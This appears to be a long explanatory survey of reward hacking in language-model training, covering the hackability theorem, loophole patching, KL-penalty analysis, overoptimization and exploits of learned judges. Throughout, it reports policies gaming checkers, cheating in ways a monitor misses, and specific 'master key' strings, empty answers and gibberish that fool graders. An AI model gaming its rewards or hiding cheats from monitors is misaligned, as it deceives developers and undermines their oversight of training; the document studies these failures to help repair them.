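The Qwen Team supports its claim that reward hacking is inevitable by citing Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They define hacking by comparing two reward functions, such as the score used in training and the true reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

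$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. The theorem states that if the set of policies contains an open set, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. An open set contains, for each of its policies, every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

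A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function increases in one fixed direction in the space of those frequencies. If two functions' directions differ, some change in the frequencies raises the average reward under one and lowers it under the other, and in an open set of policies that change can always be made small enough to stay within the set.

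Suppose the vowel task allows three answers: a clear function with a true value of 1, a correct but unreadable function worth 0.9, and a blank worth 0. The test awards them 1, 1 and 0. A policy that gives the clear function 90% of the time and otherwise a blank scores 0.90 on the test and has a true value of 0.90. A policy that gives the unreadable function 95% of the time and otherwise a blank scores 0.95 on the test, but its true value is only 0.855. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the test score but lowers the true value by 0.045, so the pair is hackable. If a worthless lookup table replaces the unreadable function, the second policy's true value falls to 0 and the loss grows to 0.90. The pair is hackable under the theorem in both cases, because the theorem concerns only the order of the policies and not the size of the loss.

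Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if we consider only plausible policies, such as those that score close to the best possible or those that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, where some unhackable stand-in for the true reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem for finite lists also requires that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line. The first version of the vowel example meets this requirement. If the only policies are to give one of the three answers every time, the test never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

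Real language models fit neither case neatly. A network has far fewer weights than there are separate probabilities to set, one for each possible next word after each possible text. The policies it can represent therefore form a lower-dimensional subset of the full space and contain no open set. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a useful unhackable reward exists and one where it does not. A given verifier may well rank some pair of policies the wrong way round in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove this for a particular network.

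Training may not reach the bad policy even when a reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because the robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, which no one expects it to learn. The theorem therefore doesn't show that hacking is inevitable.

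*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what developers worry about. The training reward must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the training reward has a lower true reward than the base policy. Suppose the base policy for the vowel task has a true value of 0.5. Optimizing the test could then lead to the unreadable function, worth 0.9, which is an improvement, or to the lookup table, worth 0, which is hacking. The stricter definition treats these two cases alike. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under the looser definition, its method can produce a repaired reward that is not hackable.

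The theorem makes no assumption about where a reward comes from, so it applies equally to a test suite and a reward model. Pessimists can fairly use it to argue that a written check is not safe merely because it is written. But the theorem compares two fixed rewards and does not cover finding or repairing errors, so we cannot use it to determine whether a person can read the error, whether one repair removes it, or whether repairs accumulate.

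### How patching could hide what it leaves

Suppose a verifier has 100 loopholes. Eighty are conspicuous, and a review has a 0.9 chance of finding each one. Twenty are inconspicuous, and the chance is 0.1. The developer repairs everything a review finds and then reviews again. On average, rounded to whole numbers, this happens:

| Review | Loopholes found | Loopholes left | Share of those left that are inconspicuous |
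|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 26 | 69% |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 95% |
| 3 | 2 | 15 | 99% |

Between the first two reviews, the number of loopholes found falls by 88%, while the number remaining falls by only 35%, from 26 to 17. A developer who judges progress by the number found will think the verifier is much closer to sound than it is. This happens because each review mainly removes the loopholes that are easiest to find, even if nobody conceals anything.

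A more careful developer might try to estimate how many loopholes remain, but the estimate can be far too low. Ecologists estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same method can be applied to two independent reviews of the original verifier. Each review finds 74 loopholes, and about 65 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 74 × 74 / 65, or roughly 84. Together the reviews have found 83, which would leave one. In fact 17 are left. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that every loophole is equally easy to find, when some are harder to find than others.

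The stopping rule in *MiMo-V2.6* has a similar problem. If 12 loopholes remain and an attacking agent has a 0.1 chance of finding each, it will find none of them 28% of the time. Running the agent several times helps with loopholes it rarely finds, but not with those it cannot find at all.

Training may hide cheating in a second way, by changing the policy's behaviour as well as which loopholes remain. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* warns that developers may train away visible cheating without checking what happens to cheating that is harder to detect. If a monitor lowers the reward whenever it detects a cheat, an undetected cheat gets a higher reward than a detected one. A model might learn to stop cheating, or to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

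A developer who counts only flagged cheating cannot tell these outcomes apart. The Qwen Team added a monitor of this kind, and the share of attempts that passed with flagged cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, but any cheat the monitor missed counted as a clean pass. To find new tricks, the team has a reviewing agent periodically read a sample of attempts and add recurring patterns to the monitor's list. This is sensible, but it relies on the agent noticing what the monitor missed.

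The obvious reply is that patching improves the verifier. After two reviews, the policy can no longer exploit 83 of the 100 loopholes, and the 17 that remain were there from the start. A developer who refused to patch in order to keep the problem visible would still have all 100. If repairs create no new loopholes and every old one has at least a 0.1 chance of being found in each review, 29 reviews would bring the expected number below one. On those assumptions, patching hides the remaining loopholes for a while but eventually removes them.

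The reply depends on the repairs being real. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked seven exploitable coding tasks that a language-model judge had reported as repaired and found that only one was. The reply also depends on whether the policy can find loopholes that reviewers miss. The last 17 may do little damage if they are as hard for the policy to stumble on as they are for a reviewer to spot, but the policy makes far more attempts than any reviewer can read. An exploit that it produces once in 10,000 attempts will turn up about a hundred times in a million, and every time it passes, training makes it more likely.

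## How training pressure acts on a pass/fail check and on a graded score

Training also raises the probability of every honest answer that passes, so whether an exploit becomes more common relative to honest answers depends on how their scores compare. A pass/fail check gives an undetected exploit and an honest solution the same score of 1. A graded score, such as a reward model's output, can be higher for an exploit than for any honest answer, and stronger training pressure then favours the exploit.

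### Why a pass/fail reward can hold the share of exploits steady

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to stop the policy drifting too far from its starting point. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities come apart. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

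where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ means harder training.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy for a single prompt in a few lines. The proof adds a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

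$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \lambda \Big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\Big)$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$r(y) - \beta \left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

So each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its score.

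Suppose the starting policy gives honest passing answers with probability $q$ and exploits with probability $p$. Under a pass/fail reward both score 1, so both get the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and it cancels:

$$\frac{\text{exploits}}{\text{all passes}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + q\,e^{1/\beta}} = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

The share doesn't depend on $\beta$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the starting policy with failing answers removed and the relative probabilities of passing answers unchanged.

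Suppose the policy solves the vowel task honestly 20% of the time and returns a lookup table 0.1% of the time, so $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.001$. Exploits then make up about 0.5% of passes before, during and after training. Their share of all answers rises from 0.1% to nearly 0.5%, but only because the failing answers disappear.

The same formula gives a very different result for a nearly impossible task. With $q = 0.0001$ and $p = 0.01$, exploits make up 99% of passes. Before training, they are easy to miss because the policy fails about 99% of the time. After hard training, it passes almost every time, nearly always by cheating.

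Exploits can also become a larger share of all passes while their share of passes on each task stays fixed. With 90 tasks like the first and 10 like the second, exploits make up about 1% of all passes at the start, because the policy rarely passes the hard tasks, and about 10% once it passes everything. A developer therefore can't infer from a tenfold rise in cheating that the policy is learning new exploits, because filtering out failures alone would produce the same figures.

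### When an exploit can outscore every honest answer

Now suppose a reward model gives honest answers a score of 1 and an exploit 1.5. The factors no longer cancel. The ratio of exploits to honest answers becomes

$$\frac{p}{q}\, e^{0.5/\beta}$$

which grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. With the vowel task's starting probabilities, exploits make up the following share of honest answers and exploits combined:

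| $\beta$ | Pass/fail (both score 1) | Graded (honest 1, exploit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99% |

The same thing happens without any training when a developer uses best-of-n sampling, which means sampling $n$ answers from the policy and keeping the one with the highest score. If the grader scores an exploit above every honest answer, the developer gets an exploit whenever the sample contains one. The probability of this is $1 - (1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the probability that a single answer is an exploit. With $p = 0.001$, that is 10% for 100 answers, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. A pass/fail check does not rank the passing answers, so a random choice among them gives an exploit 0.5% of the time, however many answers there are.

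Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this carefully for reward models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimized a policy against a small model and tracked what the gold model thought of the results. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

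$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and his co-authors chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. The policy ended up nearer its starting point, but its gold score at a given distance was no better.

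These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. Extra data raises the limit very slowly. Taken literally, the formula requires raising $M$ to the fourth power to double the gain, which would turn 10,000 comparisons into $10^{16}$.

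### Rare answers with enormous scores

How bad overoptimization gets also depends on how large the grader's rare errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the grader's error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, so enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare.

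When the errors have heavy tails, a KL penalty may give no protection. Suppose the starting policy's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so that one in a trillion scores above a million. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward but less than 0.001 to the KL divergence, because the policy behaves as before almost every time. Kwa and his co-authors prove that policies of this kind can reach any average reward, with almost no divergence, while being no more useful than the starting policy. By contrast, they prove that if the errors and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value is unbounded, weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true value as high as one likes.

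The two reward models Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed. A search for token sequences that the larger model overrated found only small gains, which required a large KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would require about 13 units of divergence and add a few hundredths of a point to the average reward. So the theorem about heavy tails probably doesn't describe those models. The more reassuring theorem about light tails may not describe them either, because it requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors are not.

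A pass/fail check rules out the heavy-tailed case, since no answer can score above 1. To add 0.1 to its average reward by cheating, a policy has to turn at least a tenth of its answers from failures into cheats, which is much easier to notice than one absurd answer in 100,000. But any reward with an upper limit has this property, including a reward model whose output a developer has limited to the range from 0 to 1. A written score may have no upper limit. For example, a program that scores code by dividing the old running time by the new one will give an enormous reward to anything that makes the timer wrongly read almost zero.

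### Where the fixed share breaks down

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the best policy for one prompt under a KL penalty, assuming the network can represent any policy. Real training departs from each of these conditions.

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO in this case by treating each prompt as a choice among a handful of routes to an answer. The policy learns from a route only when it samples it, so a route that is twice as common gets about twice the push. Among routes with equal rewards, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces all the others. When each update carries its own KL penalty, the passing routes all grow by the same factor, and this advantage disappears.

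On the vowel task, winner-takes-all training would usually help. If most honest answers use the same simple loop, the loop wins and the lookup table disappears. But if the 20% of honest answers came from 400 different routes, each with a probability of 0.05%, the lookup table at 0.1% would be the most common single route, and in Rad's model it would win. This could matter in practice because exploits often look alike across attempts, while good solutions to an open-ended task may not.

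In this model, an exploit with a probability of exactly zero never becomes more likely, but a very rare one can still become common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists several cases in which models found exploits during reinforcement learning alone. For example, the policy learned to cheat in two of eight such runs on the number puzzle whose test it could edit.

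Keeping the penalty does not guarantee the fixed share either, because a network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Dymetman built an example with three symbols, sequences of length three, and a check that the first symbol matched the last. Nine sequences passed, but the policy could see only the previous symbol when choosing the next. As $\beta$ fell, the policy moved 97% of its probability onto the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and then 97% onto one of those three. The ideal policy would have given about half of its probability to the six other passing sequences, which do not repeat a single symbol. Dymetman argues that it is easy for a network to concentrate on a few passing answers but hard to keep all of them in their original proportions. If an exploit is among the easiest passing answers to reproduce reliably, its share could rise far above $p/(p+q)$.

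The most serious difficulty is that a policy often chooses a strategy rather than a particular answer. Suppose it tries honestly 99.9% of the time and succeeds in 20% of those tries, and cheats 0.1% of the time and always passes. The ideal policy would keep the successful honest tries and drop the failures, so cheating would stay at 0.5% of passes. But a network that can't yet predict which tries will succeed can only choose between trying honestly, which scores 0.2 on average, and cheating, which scores 1. The pass/fail check then acts as a graded score over strategies, with cheating ranked first. If the network can change only how often it cheats, the formula with $\beta = 0.1$ puts cheating at 75% of answers.

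Training experiments with planted errors show this happening. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with several decimal numbers and altered the answer checker. In one version, any answer containing the word "python" passed. The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its ability to do the sums collapsed. According to Gupta and Joshi, it ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered checker. In another version, the word was "Certainly". The model put this in front of its usual working, which did less harm, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Once every answer passes, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so the model stops improving.

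These outcomes depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much the trigger helped. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcomes. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse in cases where false positives were very rare at the start.

Random errors are much less dangerous, because a model can't learn a strategy that exploits them. In Rad and colleagues' model, they only slow learning as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Other models were less robust, and one collapsed when 30% were reversed.

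### Training on test suites with real gaps

Egashira and his co-authors planted errors that a model could trigger with one word, but real test suites mostly fail by testing too little. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training on MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP+, a later project, added about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks, with either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, using GRPO without a KL penalty.

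The original tests passed many programs that failed the extra tests, and training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. But on tasks kept out of training, the final results of training with the two sets of tests differed by only 0.20 points, and Zhang estimates that the likely upper limit of the gap is 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

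This is what the fixed share predicts, since all passing programs in a group get the same advantage and nothing in the update favours the false positives. Zhang also sampled the models before training and found that they already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, so training had selected existing errors. In 9 of 11 cases involving the most persistent gaps, these outputs made up at least as large a share of false positives before training as after.

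Tasks varied widely around this average. Before training, Zhang scored each task by how many of the untrained model's passing programs failed the extra tests. On tasks where some of them failed, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. On tasks where all of them failed, false positives made up 94.6% of the passing answers in groups that contained both passes and failures. Few of those groups had a correct program to learn from. These tasks resemble the nearly impossible one above, with $q$ close to zero.

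Some of the false positives may not have been wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821, judged 48% to be real errors and attributed the rest to causes such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

The result is reassuring about ordinary gaps in tests, but it covers only small models, short tasks and short training. Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps with two other small models and still found no growth in false positives, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise. More importantly, the wrong programs looked like real attempts at the task. For the most persistent gap, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed, so there was no common trick to learn. By contrast, a word like "python" or a command that overwrites the tests works on every prompt. The share of false positives seems to stay fixed when the errors are accidental and a policy can't easily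 learn to produce them.

### Training on deliberately damaged verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of faulty grader on one task. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's tool calls based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. The model must explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, a program can work out exactly which features caused the decision. The true score rewards the model for citing those features and penalizes it for citing others.

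They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact score and against damaged versions of it, while recording the exact score throughout. The model started at 0.731 on rules it had not seen in training. It ended as follows, with two figures where they ran the training twice:

| Reward used in training | Type | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Written, graded | 0.838, 0.905 |
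| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | Written, graded | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Share of the relevant features cited | Written, graded | 0.692 |
| Is the decision itself correct? | Written, pass/fail | 0.714 |
| Exact formula, with a language model reading the explanation | Partly learned, graded | 0.865 |

The second reward contains no neural network, but it still produced textbook overoptimization. Citing more features can never make an explanation less sufficient, so the model padded its explanations with unnecessary ones. In one late example, it cited eight features when three settled the decision. In the first run, the faulty score reached 0.940 on the unseen rules while the true score fell to 0.667. The third reward also ignores irrelevant citations, and the model exploited it in the same way.

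With the pass/fail reward, nearly every answer scored 1 because nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. If all answers get the same score, the formula for $\pi^*$ returns the starting policy, and the true score did stay close to where it began. The reward was useless for teaching good explanations, but it didn't push the model towards padding.

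The language-model judge did no measurable harm, as its run scored level with the average of the two exact runs. This is only one run, and the judge only picked out which features an explanation cited, after which a written formula calculated the score. A reward model that judges the whole explanation would have far more room for error.

When the grader randomly misread each feature with a probability of 15%, the true score fell to 0.678 and 0.648, about as low as under the sufficiency reward. The reward also stayed low in those runs, so a developer would at least have seen that something was wrong.

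Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. In all ten new runs, training with the sufficiency reward produced worse results than training with the exact reward, and in seven the gap was more than two standard errors. But the gap was smaller than before, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. In one repeat, the pass/fail reward did as badly as the sufficiency reward. The direction of the effect looks consistent, but its size could be very different for another task or a larger model.

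### A difference between scores, not between written and learned graders

In these experiments, whether the grader can rank an exploit above honest work predicts the outcome much better than whether a programmer wrote the grader. A test suite that awards marks for each test passed is written by a programmer but gives a graded score, which is how the lookup-table compiler beat the real one. A speed score is also programmer-written and graded. A neural network with a pass mark is learned, but its result is pass/fail.

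A developer can turn a graded score into a pass/fail check without repairing any of the grader's errors. With the reward model that gives honest answers 1 and the exploit 1.5, counting anything above 0.9 as a pass removes the exploit's advantage. By the formula, the exploit again stays at 0.5% of passes, though the reward model still overrates it as much as before. The change also discards some information, so the policy can no longer learn to turn an acceptable answer into an excellent one. The pass mark has to be in the right place too, because at 1.2 only the exploit would pass.

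Pass/fail grading doesn't protect either a learned grader or a hand-written one from tricks that work on every problem. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs on maths problems in which a language model judged each answer with only a yes or a no. Five collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted.

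## Whether errors in learned graders can be repaired too

A developer whose judge accepts empty answers can reject them with one line of code that runs before the judge. This doesn't improve the judge, which may still accept an answer that consists of a single colon. A common view is that repair can't go much further, because a learned grader's errors are spread through millions or billions of weights.

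Nearly every error in a neural network is caused by many weights at once, but the inputs that trigger the error may still fit a short description, such as "any answer that is only a colon". When they do, a developer can reproduce the error, retrain the network to correct it and test the result.

### Where the errors come from

Training a reward model constrains only the scores of the answers in its training pairs. Suppose a reward model $r$ fits those pairs well, and let $h$ be any function that is zero on every answer in them. Then for each training pair

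$$\sigma\big((r+h)(y_1) - (r+h)(y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

so $r + h$ fits exactly as well as $r$. The scores of all other answers depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues saw this happen in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). They trained two reward models on the same preferences, each in a different random order. On ordinary answers, the gap between the two models' scores had almost no correlation (−0.05) with quality, as measured by a larger gold model. They then trained a policy to find answers that one model scored highly and the other scored low. On those answers the correlation was −0.70, so answers with a larger gap tended to be worse.

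Limited data can also lead a network to rely on surface features. If the correct solutions in its training data usually open with "Let's solve this step by step", the network can reduce its training error by giving credit for the phrase. This does little harm as long as real solutions follow, but it becomes an exploit once a policy learns to write the phrase without a solution. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on language-model judges, reports that cheerful emojis made some judges of harmful content more lenient.

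These errors resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool a network, such as a photograph with changes too small to see that make a classifier mislabel it. The closest parallel for reward models comes from Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They replaced every word fragment in a language model's output with another according to a fixed scrambled list, so that the reward model received gibberish, and trained the language model on the resulting scores. The main reward model they attacked had ranked first on a public benchmark. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5, random gibberish −3.4, and the optimized gibberish 43.8. All 800 optimized outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

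Reading these outputs would not reveal the fault. In a variant of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens of an output scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 scored more than 30, so no short fragment explains the high score.

A policy in ordinary training is unlikely to find such outputs, because it starts from normal language. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) compares attack strings by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a language model has at each step. Strings built by following a network's gradients have perplexities between a million and a hundred million, so a policy would practically never write them. The paper instead searches among continuations to which the judge assigns high probability, and finds strings with perplexities between 1 and 100 that fool it. These strings are a much greater danger in training than optimized gibberish, and they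 are easier to read.

### Why a more accurate judge was easier to exploit

In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared written and learned checkers on mathematics problems with short answers. More than 99% of the answers that the written checkers accepted were right. But they rejected 14% of right answers on average, because they missed equivalences such as 3 hours and 180 minutes. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models.

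The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck every answer that the written rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf DeepSeek model doing the rechecking, the trained policy averaged 58.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1% using the rules alone. They then fine-tuned the DeepSeek model to judge answers better. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

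The improved judge failed when it was used in training. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply, but evaluations by GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an independent check, showed no similar improvement. The policy had learned to submit either a single character such as "{" or long gibberish. When the researchers used the written rules alone or the DeepSeek model without fine-tuning, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's evaluations.

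The accuracy figures came from answers that models wrote while trying to solve the problems. If a test set has no answers that are just a brace, a judge can accept every brace-only answer without lowering its measured accuracy. Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for producing the answers that the test set left out.

Huang and colleagues also tried 13 kinds of hand-made attack on each judge. Fine-tuning had made some of them more successful and others less:

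| Attack | Success before fine-tuning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with a claim that the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Instructions addressed to the judge | 5.3% | 16.1% |
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |

Their gibberish worked half as often as before, yet it was still one of the two exploits the policy found. Fine-tuning doesn't always make judges this weak. Other researchers fine-tuned xVerify-0.5B to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and it accepted at most 0.4% of answers under each attack in the table. But resisting hand-made attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving hundreds of steps of training.

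*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between passing a test and holding up in training. It studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The team first searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On the smaller of two Skywork models, the best string raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.92, even on problems the search had not used. It barely affected the larger Skywork model, and scores fell slightly on a third model, from Alibaba's Qwen family.

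The Qwen model looked safe by this test, but a policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against it reached a perfect reward within 100 training steps while its accuracy dropped to zero. The policy answered every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model penalizes wrong steps, and a solution's total score is the score of its worst step, so a sentence with no mathematics contains no wrong step to lower the score. This exploit is easy to describe, and a developer could block it with a written rule that the solution must reach the correct final answer.

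The policy trained against the small Skywork model learned an exploit that was harder to identify. The policy's reward passed 0.8 while its accuracy never rose above 4%. When another model reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from style, and no simple rule would block that. Both results come from a small policy attempting competition problems that it could almost never solve, which left few correct solutions for training to reinforce.

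### What a stronger grader cures

If errors come from the limits of a network's training, a better network should make fewer of them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this on open-ended medical and scientific questions. The researchers trained a policy on rubric scores from either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and had three leading models check those criteria against the same answers. They counted a credit as wrong if all three models rejected it.

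Under the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

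The stronger grader model wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times as the weaker one, but its errors were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both graders gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or were only roughly on topic.

Using the strong grader also left a fault unrelated to how it read the rubric. After training with it, leading models that used the medical rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but when they judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to errors it should avoid.

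A rubric is written text, so someone can try to repair this fault by editing it. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a way to do this automatically. An attacking model looks for answers that beat an honest one under a rubric, and the system adds criteria to stop them. Each added criterion removed about 0.23 of the exploit's lead, on a normalised scale. After the repairs, the honest answer came out ahead on 33% of the attacked tasks, up from 0.1%, but exploits still did at least as well on the rest. Editing a grader's instructions therefore may not work as cleanly as changing a unit test.

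### Master keys

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered an unusually clear exploit of learned graders when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared a smaller policy's answers with reference answers and replied yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. By the end, 94% of them were just the words "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of all answers correct.

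The researchers call such strings master keys. They tested ten, including a blank space, a colon, and the word "Solution" in four languages. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 53.6% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for 57.7% of the questions in MATH, a harder set. These models are old, and current ones may reject all ten strings.

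Larger judges were not reliably safer. Averaged over all the tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted master keys 66.8% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. So the researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the submitted answer and the reference. The large model's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH.

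This repair is much like a code patch because it changes one piece of readable text, follows from an explanation of the fault, and leaves the weights unchanged. It was less effective on a set of general reasoning questions, where the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% and a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

Retraining worked on all the question sets. The researchers took 20,000 questions, had a model write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which was usually an announcement such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode". They labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the added sentences was one of the ten master keys. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge, Master-RM, accepted master keys 0.1% of the time on average, and 2.9% for the worst combination of master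 key and question set.

The 20,000 extra examples account for only part of the improvement. Another team had already trained the same base model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, and its judge accepted master keys only 1.1% of the time. Most of the drop from 12.6% therefore came from ordinary training in how to judge, and perhaps from a different prompt. The extra examples helped most in the worst case, where they cut the acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

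Li and colleagues later tested both judges on new strings, which they had found by searching general-purpose models. The table gives the percentage of questions on which at least one string fooled the judge:

| Strings | Extra examples in training? | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten master keys | No | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Ten master keys | Yes (Master-RM) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
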